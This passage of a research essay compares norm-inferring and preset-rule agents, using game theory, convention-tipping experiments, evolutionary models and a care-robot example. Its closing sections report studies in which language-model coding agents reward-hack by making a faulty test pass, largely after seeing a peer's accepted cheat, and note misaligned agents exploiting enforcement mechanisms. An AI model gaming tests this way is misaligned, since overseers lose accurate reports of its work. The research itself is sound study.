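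The most obvious way to learn doesn't achieve this. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes an agent that always chooses the action with the best record so far. If two actions take turns yielding 1 point, the agent can choose the wrong one in every round and earn nothing, while sticking to either action would have earned about half a point per round. Here an agent with an arbitrary preset rule easily beats the learner. Choosing at random, with higher probabilities for actions that have done well, solves the problem. With two actions that yield between 0 and 1 point, one standard algorithm of this kind falls short of the better action by at most about 0.017 points per round on average over 10,000 rounds. But the comparison holds the sequence of payoffs constant. An opponent trying to make the agent fail could defeat a preset rule just as easily.

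Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a partner that plans ahead can earn from a no-regret learner. Under mild assumptions, a partner that knows the game can always earn nearly its Stackelberg value per round. It only has to keep playing roughly the strategy it would have committed to, and the learner will find the best response.

A partner can sometimes get more than this from mean-based learners, which nearly always choose an action whose total past payoff is the highest or close to it. Several popular algorithms work this way. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the partner chooses between two actions and the learner among three. The table shows the partner's payoff first, with the small bonus in the first cell set at 0.01.

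| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner plays top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Partner plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The partner would like to play bottom while the learner plays right. But if it plays bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the partner loses 2 points. If it plays bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 against any response. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

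Over 1,000 rounds, the partner can do much better with a plan in two stages.

1. It plays top for 500 rounds. The learner soon settles on left, and the partner earns about 0. By the end of this stage, left would have earned the learner 5 points in total, right 0 and middle −500.
2. It then plays bottom for 500 rounds. The total for left falls below zero after about five rounds. Middle is now the learner's best action and its total rises by 1 each round, but it started so far behind that it reaches zero only at the very end. The learner therefore plays right almost throughout, and the partner earns 2 points per round.

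Over the 1,000 rounds, the partner averages about 1 point per round and the learner earns roughly nothing. The learner still has almost no regret in the technical sense, because no single action played in every round would have earned it more.

A stricter kind of algorithm prevents this. A no-swap-regret learner also does nearly as well as it would have done if it had replaced every use of one action with another. In the example, replacing right with middle would have gained almost 500 points, so a no-swap-regret learner would not have kept playing right. Deng and colleagues prove that no partner can get more than its Stackelberg value per round from such a learner in the long run. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner if it has only two actions, or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Hartline explains that a known method converts any no-regret algorithm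 into a no-swap-regret one, so a developer can choose this protection.

These results give little support to fixed rules. An agent that plays the same strategy in every round can't get more than its Stackelberg value from a learner that finds the best response. The partner in the example got more because it planned ahead and changed its behaviour halfway through. This suggests that the agent best able to exploit a flexible agent is another flexible agent that plans further ahead.

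However, this limit doesn't always protect the learner much. The care robot has only two actions in the shopping game, so the neighbours' robot can't get more than its own Stackelberg value. But that value is 4, its best possible outcome. It can get almost 4 per day against any no-regret care robot by coming every morning, which leaves the care robot with about 1. To get 2, the care robot would have to keep coming in the evening while earning nothing, and a no-regret algorithm doesn't do that for long.

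### What a better-informed partner can hide

In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) studied whether a player who doesn't fully know the game can make up for this by playing long enough. Both players choose a learning algorithm in advance and care about their long-run payoff. The results concern equilibria, in which neither player would gain by switching algorithms.

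If one player knows the game completely, there is always an equilibrium in which she gets her Stackelberg value. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct games in which the other player, whose initial information is imperfect, gets less than his average Stackelberg value in every equilibrium, however many rounds they play. Such games exist even when his initial information is very accurate.

The informed player keeps her advantage by hiding what she knows. Suppose the neighbours' robot needs to carry the shopping in the morning some weeks and only prefers to in others. If the care robot would insist on evenings whenever it noticed that mornings were only a preference, the neighbours' robot does better to behave the same way every week, which leaves the care robot nothing to learn from. In other cases the less informed player works out which game she is playing but can't use the knowledge,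 because an algorithm that used it would have given her partner a reason to behave differently from the start. Good's theorem on free information doesn't apply here, because the evidence depends on what the learner would do with it.

Evidence from outside the game can remove the disadvantage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the less informed player can get her Stackelberg value if she receives signals that become more accurate over time and don't depend on her partner's behaviour. For the care robot, these signals could come from a shared calendar that shows when the neighbours are at home.

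The gap may also disappear if neither player starts with complete knowledge. In one of their examples, there are two possible games, and the player with less initial information has an action that earns her between 1 and 2 points in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other, so she learns which game it is by playing it once. Her partner's payoffs are identical in both games, so he learns nothing from them and now knows less than she does.

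These results show an advantage for the informed player, which is not necessarily an advantage for fixed rules. In the equilibrium that gives the informed player her Stackelberg value, she plays one strategy throughout, but she chose it because she knew the game. An agent with preset rules is just as rigid but lacks that knowledge, so it may commit to something to which its partners respond badly. The norm-inferring agent can also be the informed one. After a month in the building, the care robot may know exactly which days its neighbours are out, which a new robot with preset rules would not know.

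### Why learners are hard to steer

In these models, the partner who profits from a learner usually knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, removed this assumption and found that the partner can no longer count on its Stackelberg value. They describe two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever algorithm the partner uses, some no-regret learner makes it fall short by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The learner does this by hiding its payoffs in how it responds, so concealment can work for learners too.

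Zhang and colleagues also show that steering becomes possible again if the partner can estimate the learner's payoffs reasonably well in an initial phase that takes up a vanishing share of the rounds. The partner can do this, for example, if the learner has two actions and each of its adjustments increases its payoff. A simple care robot in the shopping game might well fit this description.

Choosing what to commit to is even harder when partners keep changing. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who meets a follower of a randomly drawn type in each round and doesn't know in advance what the types might want. If she sees only how followers respond, no algorithm can guarantee that her average payoff will approach that of the best commitment. If she also learns each follower's type afterwards, an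 algorithm can guarantee this, with a total shortfall that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. A robot in a busy lobby mostly sees how strangers respond and seldom learns what they wanted, so its designers would have trouble finding the best rule for it to commit to. Uncertainty about other people can therefore harm committed agents as well as agents that infer norms.

A learner can also resist by punishing its partner for playing strategies close to the Stackelberg strategy, as a proof in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes. The learner acts as though it had different payoffs, which can induce the partner to give up that strategy even if the partner has received correct advice about the game. The learner still satisfies the no-swap-regret condition.

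Even a partner who knows everything about a learner may be unable to find the best plan against it. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) assume that the partner knows both players' payoffs and exactly how the learner updates. They prove that, for a broad class of mean-based learners, no efficient algorithm can come within a certain constant per round of the best plan in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty disappears when one player's gain is always the other's loss. The result protects learners only to a limited extent, because it concerns the hardest games, in which the number of actions can be large. A partner can also do damage without the best plan, and the two-stage plan in the example above took hardly any computation.

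The learner can also benefit from commitment. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2025), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider treat the learning algorithm as the commitment. The learner announces how it will respond to every possible history, and a partner whose payoffs it doesn't know then chooses the best sequence of actions against that algorithm. They show how to efficiently compute the best no-regret algorithm for this purpose. With this algorithm, the learner in effect offers each type of partner a pattern of play, and falls back on no-swap-regret learning if the partner deviates.

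If the learner doesn't have to be no-regret, it can sometimes do better still. In the shopping game, the care robot could commit to coming every evening, however often the neighbour fails to appear. A neighbour that knew this and could still adjust would come in the evening too, and the care robot would get 2. An agent can therefore hold firm on this one point and still learn about everything else in its surroundings. But convincing the neighbour of this commitment is difficult, and both get nothing if the neighbour is just as firmly committed to mornings.

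### Committed minorities

In groups larger than two, a few committed agents may be able to change what everyone else does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The pair earned money if both typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added people who were told to always use the same alternative name.

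When these committed people made up less than a quarter of the group, they failed. By the last round, only 6 per cent of the other members on average were using the new name. When they made up 25 to 27 per cent of the group, 72 to 100 per cent of the others adopted it. In one case, one more committed person made the difference between failure and success.

A simple model of the participants explains why the change is so sudden. In it, each person remembers about the last 12 interactions and uses the name that was more common in them. If 15 per cent of partners use the new name, the chance that it came up in at least seven of those 12 interactions is about 0.07 per cent. At 25 per cent, the chance is about 1.4 per cent, or 20 times higher. Each person who switches increases the share of partners using the new name, which makes others more likely to switch.

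Centola and colleagues stress that the critical mass is not always a quarter. Their model predicts a smaller one for people with shorter memories and a slightly larger one for people attached to the old convention. The participants had no reason to prefer either name, but a family that has always eaten at seven may be more reluctant to change. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), later experiments by Andreoni and colleagues showed that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point.

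Groups of language models can be much easier or much harder to convert. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of agents, mostly 24 per group, play a similar naming game. All the agents in a group ran on the same model and remembered their last few interactions. They settled on a shared name without central instruction. The researchers then added agents that always used another name, and looked for the smallest number that could convert the group.

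The critical mass ranged from 2 per cent for Llama-3-70B-Instruct (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent for Llama-2-70b-Chat. Each model's groups tended to settle on a particular "strong" name, even when individual agents initially showed no preference. Overturning a strong name took many more committed agents than overturning a weak one, and groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agents abandoned the weak name without any committed agents. Testing these agents individually would not have shown how easily a group of them could change its convention.

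The payoffs in this experiment also show how much an agent loses when its commitment fails. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. If five agents in a group of 24 were committed to a new name and the other 19 kept to the old one, a committed agent would lose about 24 points per interaction, while an agent in the majority would gain about 67. If the minority were large enough to succeed, everyone would end up earning 100 points per interaction, so the committed agents would be no better off than the agents that had followed them. Commitment is worthwhile in such a game only for an agent whose owner prefers the new convention, and only if enough others share the commitment. A committed minority can succeed even if the new convention is no better for the group.

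In these experiments, any agent could meet any other, which is rare in practice. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint et al., 2026) simulated networks in which agents deal only with their own contacts. Instead of running language models live, the study used the probabilities that four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, would choose a given name after each possible sequence of recent interactions. This made it possible to place committed agents at different points in networks of 10,000 agents.

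On the most uneven network, where most agents had few contacts and a few had many, the median critical mass was 16 per cent when the researchers placed the committed agents at random, 35 per cent when they chose the agents with the fewest contacts, and 3 per cent when they chose those with the most. For most of the models, networks were easier to tip than groups in which everyone could meet. Passaro and colleagues conclude that tests on fully mixed groups can make a population look more robust than it is.

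Whether committed agents can change a norm therefore depends on their position as well as their number. A company that ran the reception desks in a large housing complex, where robots from every flat collect parcels, could probably change how all those robots queue with only a few machines of its own. A single care robot that kept to a different way of queueing would mostly just get in the way of the robots behind it.

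## How changing norms alter the comparison

A norm can change after an agent has learned it, for example because of a committed minority, a new law or a new baby in the house. An agent that was told the norm then loses its advantage unless somebody updates its rule. Without an update, it becomes an agent with preset rules that may no longer fit. Once norms change, the main comparison is therefore between agents that infer norms and agents with preset rules.

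### How often norms change and how long relearning takes

Suppose the family's limit on evening vacuuming changes with probability c each evening, and a norm-inferring robot gets it wrong for k evenings after each change. The robot then errs on a share of about c·k of all evenings. A preset rule that fits the family's norm on a share q of evenings errs on the remaining 1 − q. If all errors are equally serious, inferring the norm is better when

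c·k < 1 − q.

With c = 0.01 and k = 10, the limit changes about every 100 evenings and the inferring robot errs on about 10 per cent of them. A robot with a preset rule does better if the rule fits 95 per cent of the time, because it errs on only 5 per cent of evenings, but much worse if the rule fits half the time. The two robots err equally often when the rule fits 90 per cent of the time (q = 0.9).

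This model holds only if k is much smaller than 1/c, the average time between changes. Otherwise the norm often changes again before the robot has caught up. If each change makes the robot start over, it is right only when the norm has stayed the same for k evenings in a row, which happens with probability (1 − c)ᵏ. Inference does better if this probability is larger than q. The table uses k = 10.

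| Average time between changes | Simple estimate of evenings the robot gets right | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 evenings | 99% | 99% |
| 100 evenings | 90% | 90% |
| 20 evenings | 50% | 60% |
| 10 evenings | 0% | 35% |
| 5 evenings | −100% (impossible) | 11% |

Very fast change removes the learner's advantage because what it has learned is out of date before it can use it. If the family alternates between two limits and spends half its evenings under each, a preset rule that matches one of them is right half the time, however often the family switches. That rule beats the norm-inferring robot once the limit changes more often than about every 15 evenings. The robot could do equally well by settling on one rule itself, but only if it detected how fast the limit was switching.

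When norms rarely change, the learner's advantage may shrink because a designer has time to find out what the norm is and write a fixed rule that stays correct for years.

The robot can't make k arbitrarily small, because it also has to distinguish real changes from misleading reactions. Suppose the norm again changes about every 100 evenings, the family's reaction misleads the robot on one evening in ten, and the robot switches between two possible rules after a certain number of contrary reactions in a row. If it switches after one, it follows the wrong rule on about 11 per cent of evenings, mostly because of false alarms. If it waits for three, the figure falls to just under 4 per cent. If it waits for five, the figure rises to about 6 per cent, because the robot takes too long to notice real changes.

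Quick relearning isn't always good for animals either. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. This is a correlation, and something other than false alarms may explain it.

### When animals evolve to learn

Biologists ask a similar question about when natural selection favours learning over innate behaviour in animals. An animal with innate responses resembles an agent with fixed rules, except that its rules came from evolution.

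*Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) describes a general consensus, based on work by David Stephens (1991) and others, that learning evolves only if the environment differs between generations but is predictable within a lifetime. Without differences between generations, animals could be born with the right response, and without predictability, what an animal learns today would be useless tomorrow. For the care robot, this means that norms have to vary between homes, or change between the robot's design and its use, but stay fairly stable while the robot works in one home.

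*A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* found part of this pattern in simulations. When the environment changed rarely and only slightly, every simulated population lost the ability to learn. When it changed most often and most strongly, most populations evolved to learn individually. In between, many combined individual and social learning. Even the fastest change simulated wasn't fast enough to make learning disappear again.

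Dridi and Lehmann argue that learning can be an advantage even if the environment doesn't differ between generations, because the environment may be too complex for innate responses to cover. In their model, an animal has a limited memory, which it can fill with innate responses or use for learning. Suppose there are 1,000 possible situations and the memory has room for 20 responses. An innate response earns 1 point, a learned one 0.9 and a guess 0.5. An animal with 20 innate responses is prepared for 2 per cent of situations and earns 0.51 points on average.

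An agent that uses all its memory for learning forgets any situation it hasn't met in the last 20 steps. As long as it keeps meeting the same ten situations, it remembers the right response about 88 per cent of the time and earns about 0.85. But if each situation is drawn at random from all 1,000, it remembers only 2 per cent of them and earns slightly less than it would with innate responses. Learning therefore requires some predictability in which situations the agent meets, even though the 1,000 situations and the right responses to them never change.

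A robot can store far more than 20 rules, so memory is unlikely to be its main limit. Its designers' foresight is a more serious limit, for the reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield gave in their argument about incomplete contracts. A set of preset rules can therefore have a low q even in a household whose norms never change.

Dridi and Lehmann also criticise earlier models for comparing learners with animals that can do only one thing. Many innate responses, such as fear at the sight of a predator, depend on the situation, and preset rules can too. If the family wants quiet from seven in term time and from nine in the holidays, a designer who knows this can program both limits and the dates. The robot will then adjust immediately, and it needs inference only for changes its designers didn't foresee.

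Researchers have rarely tested the biological theory directly, partly because they can't observe the conditions under which a species evolved. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) add in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that the definition of "change" differs markedly between models. The theory is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting the rate of change at which a robot should stop learning.

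### What it takes to stay flexible

In biology, plasticity is an organism's ability to adjust to its environment. According to *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, individuals without constraints would evolve to be as plastic as possible, even if the available cues were barely informative. This resembles Good's theorem that free information never hurts a rational agent's prospects. In practice, plasticity has drawbacks, and a plastic organism may also be unable to develop some traits that a specialised one can.

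*Environmental change and the rate of phenotypic plasticity* distinguishes production costs, which an organism pays only when it adjusts, from maintenance costs, which it pays all the time to be able to detect changes and respond to them. The model of norm change so far includes only the errors that follow a change. If the robot also loses an amount m every evening, measured in errors, inference is better when

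c·k + m < 1 − q.

With c·k = 0.1 and m = 0.05, a preset rule breaks even if it fits 85 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent without maintenance. Maintenance matters most when norms are stable. If they change only every 1,000 evenings, the robot loses 0.01 to relearning and 0.05 to staying ready to relearn.

Experiments with animals have given conflicting results about how large the drawbacks of learning are. *The quick are the dead* cites studies in which fruit flies bred for better learning had shorter lives and competed less well as larvae. But *What are the costs of learning?* found no difference in lifespan or fertility between ordinary parasitic wasps and wasps bred to learn quickly. The only sign of a drawback was that the wasps' learning ability gradually declined once the researchers stopped breeding for it.

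For an artificial agent, m would include the computing needed to keep checking whether norms have changed. It would also include any mistakes that remain after learning, since the robot in the simple model gets everything right after k evenings. Current agents often still make mistakes after learning. In *NormGym*, even Claude Opus 5 failed on almost half of its test errands after 200 steps of learning, although the norm had never changed. For such agents, imperfect learning may be a bigger disadvantage than slow relearning.

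### Rogers's paradox

Agents can try to keep up with change by copying others, which usually takes less effort than finding everything out for themselves. But the anthropologist Rogers (1988) showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* that copying can spread through a population without making it any better off.

Rogers imagined a species in which some individuals learn directly from the environment, which takes effort, while others copy a member of the previous generation. When copiers are rare, they mostly copy individual learners and get fairly recent information without the effort. As they become more common, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old. Natural selection increases the number of copiers until they do no better than individual learners. The fitness of individual learners doesn't depend on what others do, so the population ends up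 as fit as it would have been without copying.

*Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating the evolution of social learning, gives an example in which everyone has a basic fitness of 1 and gains another 1 for behaving correctly. Individual learning subtracts 0.2 and succeeds half the time, so it gives 1.3 on average. Copying subtracts nothing, but in each generation the environment has a 10 per cent chance of changing, which makes all the old behaviour wrong.

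| Share of copiers | Average fitness of copiers | Average fitness of individual learners |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 83% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 1.16 | 1.30 |

The population settles at about 83 per cent copiers, with an average fitness of 1.3.

An individual that never learns may do worse than either kind of learner, so this isn't an argument for fixed rules. In the example that Rogers plots, both kinds of learner end up with a fitness of 1.1. An individual that always behaves the same way is right half the time and has a fitness of 1. It would have to be right more than 55 per cent of the time to do better than the learners. That threshold is low because individual learning in this example uses up 90 per cent of the benefit of behaving correctly.

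Selective copying solves the paradox. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a strategy of copying first and learning individually only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. With the numbers from *Model 18*, a population using this strategy would have an average fitness of about 1.87. Individuals who copy correct behaviour avoid the effort of learning it themselves, and those who copy a mistake can correct it. Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy is stable unless the environment is highly variable, copying is very inaccurate, or copying takes much more effort than individual learning.

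Critical learners don't always outcompete pure copiers when individuals interact mainly with their neighbours. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid and found that pure copying could spread even when it left the population less fit than a population of individual learners. Critical learners usually prevented this, but pure copiers displaced them under some conditions.

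Rogers's argument needs some adjustment for norms, because he assumes that the benefit of a behaviour doesn't depend on how many others share it, whereas a norm exists only because people enforce it. If everyone in a household copies an old rule and scolds those who break it, the rule isn't out of date. The paradox is more relevant when agents copy others who don't enforce the norm. For example, robots in a housing complex could keep copying one another's way of queueing long after the residents had started to object. A critical learner would copy the other robots at first, but try something else after a resident complained.

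This suggests that when norms change quickly, an agent should rely less on what others do and more on what happens to them. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* found the same in a simulation, where learners in more variable environments gave less weight to others' actions and more to the payoffs those actions brought. A norm-inferring robot would similarly pay more attention to who gets scolded than to what most people do.

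It also matters whether the norm has changed or the agent has moved. In an experiment described in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, 53 per cent of people chose the best option in the first five rounds after moving to an experienced group. When the best option changed for everyone at once, only 31 per cent did. Participants copied more after a move, which made sense because the others already knew what worked. A robot that learns quickly in a settled household may therefore be much slower when the family is still working out a new norm.

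### Artificial agents that copy everyone

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to Rogers's model. The system copies the whole human population at once, and people can copy it without the effort of learning for themselves. On average, people ended up no better adapted to their environment than if everyone had learned individually. Blocking access to the system whenever individual learning was more promising did not raise the average. The average did rise when people checked what they copied from the system and learned for themselves if it was wrong, though it rose less when the environment changed very rapidly. It could also rise substantially, even without such checks, if the system learned directly from the environment and did so easily and reliably.

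Collins and colleagues also varied how often the AI system updated. Updating less often made little difference up to a point, but updating very rarely left the whole population less well adapted, especially when the environment changed quickly. The model is highly simplified and concerns what people learn from AI, not which norms an AI system follows. Still, between updates such a system is much like an agent with preset rules.

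Regular updates could make preset rules more competitive. If the manufacturer updates the robot's rules every U evenings, a rule that has become wrong stays wrong for about U/2 evenings on average. If U is less than 2k (20 evenings in the main example), an initially correct preset rule therefore does better than a learner that needs k evenings to learn a norm. But the manufacturer would have to know each family's new norm, which it could hardly find out without asking the family or inferring it.

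### Relearning at a crossroads

Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) tested relearning before agents ran on large language models. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, they simulated vehicles at a crossroads where no vehicle had priority at first. When two vehicles were about to enter the same square, each chose to go or stop. If both went, they crashed and lost 6 points each. If only one went, it gained 5 points, and the other lost more the longer it had waited. New vehicles started with the experience of earlier ones travelling in the same direction.

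North–south traffic was 30 per cent heavier at first, and after about 25,000 time steps the east–west vehicles had learned to give way. At step 44,000 the researchers reversed the traffic pattern. Within about 6,000 steps, roughly a quarter of the original time, the north–south vehicles were giving way instead.

Mashayekhi and colleagues think the vehicles relearned faster because they had already developed a notion of norms. The vehicles also chose mostly at random in situations that were new to them, which probably slowed the original learning. *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition* reports a similar effect in fruit flies, which reversed an association between a food's smell and its bitter taste faster than they had first learned it. The time a newcomer needs to learn its first norm may therefore overstate k.

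For the vehicles, k is about 6,000. If the traffic kept reversing, a preset rule that always gave one direction priority would be right half the time. In the exact version of the model, this rule would beat the learners if reversals came more often than about once every 8,700 steps. Mashayekhi and colleagues tested only one reversal, but they expect repeated reversals to slow learning.

This calculation is rough, because the vehicles improved gradually and were not wrong for all 6,000 steps. It also treats all errors as equally serious. A preset priority rule that every vehicle follows prevents crashes even when it favours the emptier road, whereas vehicles that are still learning crash into one another. When errors differ this much in seriousness, Heiner's reliability condition is a better test than counting them.

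Mashayekhi and colleagues also compared the learned norms with a conditional preset rule, a traffic signal that responds to approaching vehicles. When one road was busier and the traffic pattern didn't change, average travel time was about 19 per cent shorter with the learned norms. But travel time doesn't include the crashes that happened during learning, so the signal may still have been better for anyone driving there in the first 20,000 steps.

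### Few tests of current agents

Few tests from 2025 or 2026 examine how quickly a language-model agent relearns after a norm changes. *NormGym* keeps the norm the same throughout an episode. Wynn and colleagues stress that norms can shift within an episode of repeated interaction, but the newcomer in their test also joins a community with a stable norm.

An earlier study, *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), did change the norms. It simulated a society of language-model agents from 2000 to 2050, with new norms every decade. An evaluator scored each agent on its behaviour and its answers to a questionnaire. The best-scoring agents survived and produced offspring that combined their traits, and these offspring replaced the worst-scoring agents. The population became better aligned with the changing norms. Individual agents also received feedback, but because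 the worst ones kept being replaced, the result doesn't show how well a single agent can relearn. A manufacturer could withdraw unsuccessful robots in this way, but a family with one robot needs that robot to adapt.

Language models can abandon an old convention, as they did in the experiments with committed minorities. But those experiments mainly measured how large the minority had to be, not how many mistakes each agent made before switching.

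A more direct test would be to change *NormGym*'s norm after 100 steps and measure how long the newcomer keeps following the old one. New and abandoned prohibitions would need separate measurements, because an agent that breaks a new prohibition gets sanctioned and can learn from it, but nobody sanctions an agent for obeying a rule that no longer exists. GPT-5.6 Sol, which kept a false belief even as other agents made 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, might take a long time to notice that a community had dropped a rule. In that case it would do no better than an agent with preset rules, although both would lose only the opportunities that the old rule denied them.

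## Learning bad norms from other agents

Suppose the care robot moves to a care home where the night staff are supposed to check on every resident every two hours. In practice they fill in the log without checking, and they mock any colleague who insists on doing the rounds. After a week the robot has correctly inferred all of this. If it then does what its colleagues expect, nobody sanctions it, and a resident who falls at midnight lies on the floor until breakfast.

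Better inference wouldn't help, because the robot has inferred the norm correctly. An agent told the norm would do just as badly, since its rule is by definition the one the staff enforce. A fixed-rule agent has an advantage here only if its rules were preset by someone who wanted the rounds done.

### Common, enforced and worth following

*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri 2014) argues that a norm is defined by the beliefs that support it. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do, such as that the night staff will skip the rounds. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do, such as that they would disapprove of a colleague who did the rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow a social norm provided they have both expectations. A person's private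 view of what ought to be done is separate from these expectations and often has less effect on behaviour.

A common habit is not necessarily a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others. Similarly, if all the night staff drink tea at three, the robot has no reason to copy them.

An enforced norm may not be worth following. Wynn and colleagues note that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule, and Bicchieri gives honour killing as an example of a norm that seems to provide no collective good. Some norms survive even though few people privately support them. In a survey the encyclopedia cites, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. The night staff may be similarly wrong about one another. If so, a robot that joins in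 would appear to support a practice that none of them wants, which could reinforce their mistake.

Sanctions can also mislead a learner if the wrong agents impose them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, although better-designed mechanisms resisted this.

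Bicchieri contrasts social norms with moral norms, which people treat as unconditional. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but a soldier who murders prisoners can't excuse it by saying that others did too. A norm-inferring agent will find this difference hard to observe, because conditional and unconditional compliance look the same as long as everybody complies. The agent would have to see what people do, and which excuses they accept, once others stop complying.

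### One accepted cheat

Language-model agents can pick up a bad practice from a single example, even when their instructions forbid it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and asked them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing the work the check is supposed to measure.

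Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the team experiments, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and led to a penalty | 68% |
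| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from different experiments and are only roughly comparable, but the main effect is far too large for that to matter. It also appeared in the other OpenAI models. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

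Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop later agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. When an automatic label marked the cheat as rejected, most agents still copied it.

Vaid also tested whether the effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The habit mostly ended with the conversation, and the models' weights never changed. A household robot that keeps one long memory would therefore be more exposed to this effect than one that starts afresh each day.

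In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. Vaid chose only the position of the first cheater, so this gap may partly reflect other differences, such as warnings that reduced cheating throughout some networks. About a third of the agents worked on a second problem, and none of them cheated.

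### Permission, method or incentive

Vaid's main explanation is that acceptance works as permission, because it shows what the group tolerates. If so, the agent is inferring a norm. But a teammate's accepted cheat also shows the agent how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, and that passing is rewarded. The agent might therefore be copying the method or responding to the incentive, without inferring any norm.

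Some of the cheating can't be imitation, because agents with nobody to copy also cheated. Vaid gave lone agents one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted, and 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Agents also cheated more often after seeing six honest teammates fail (14 per cent) than when the record was empty (none). Both results suggest that agents respond to what earns a pass.

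Other results favour imitation. When a record contained a cheat but no labels and no sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated, so a working example was often enough without any sign of approval. A chat message in which the cheater endorsed the cheat made no difference, although it should have been informative to an agent looking for the group's norm.

There is also some evidence, though weaker, that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat in all 84 cases, but copied the same cheat in only 72 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. The note about the audit also reduced copying, but it mentioned a penalty, so it changed the incentive as well as the permission. Vaid also measured activity inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told that cheating was permitted. The activity scored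 0.49 when the cheat was labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it was unlabelled, but the margins of error overlap.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams with a randomly assigned scripted teammate. Each agent in a team had a different task with one faulty test, so it could not copy a teammate's code. With a silent teammate, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated. The rate rose to 66.2 per cent when the teammate admitted to cheating and added that everyone does it, and fell to 55.7 per cent when the teammate honestly reported the faulty test.

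The bad example had a far smaller effect than Vaid's, probably because there was less behavior left to change. Ozer and colleagues had told every agent that its three previous attempts had failed and drawn criticism, so most were already cheating without a bad example. In the researchers' earlier work, two of the seven models never cheated and one always did, and here too the teammate affected only models that didn't already consistently cheat or consistently refrain.

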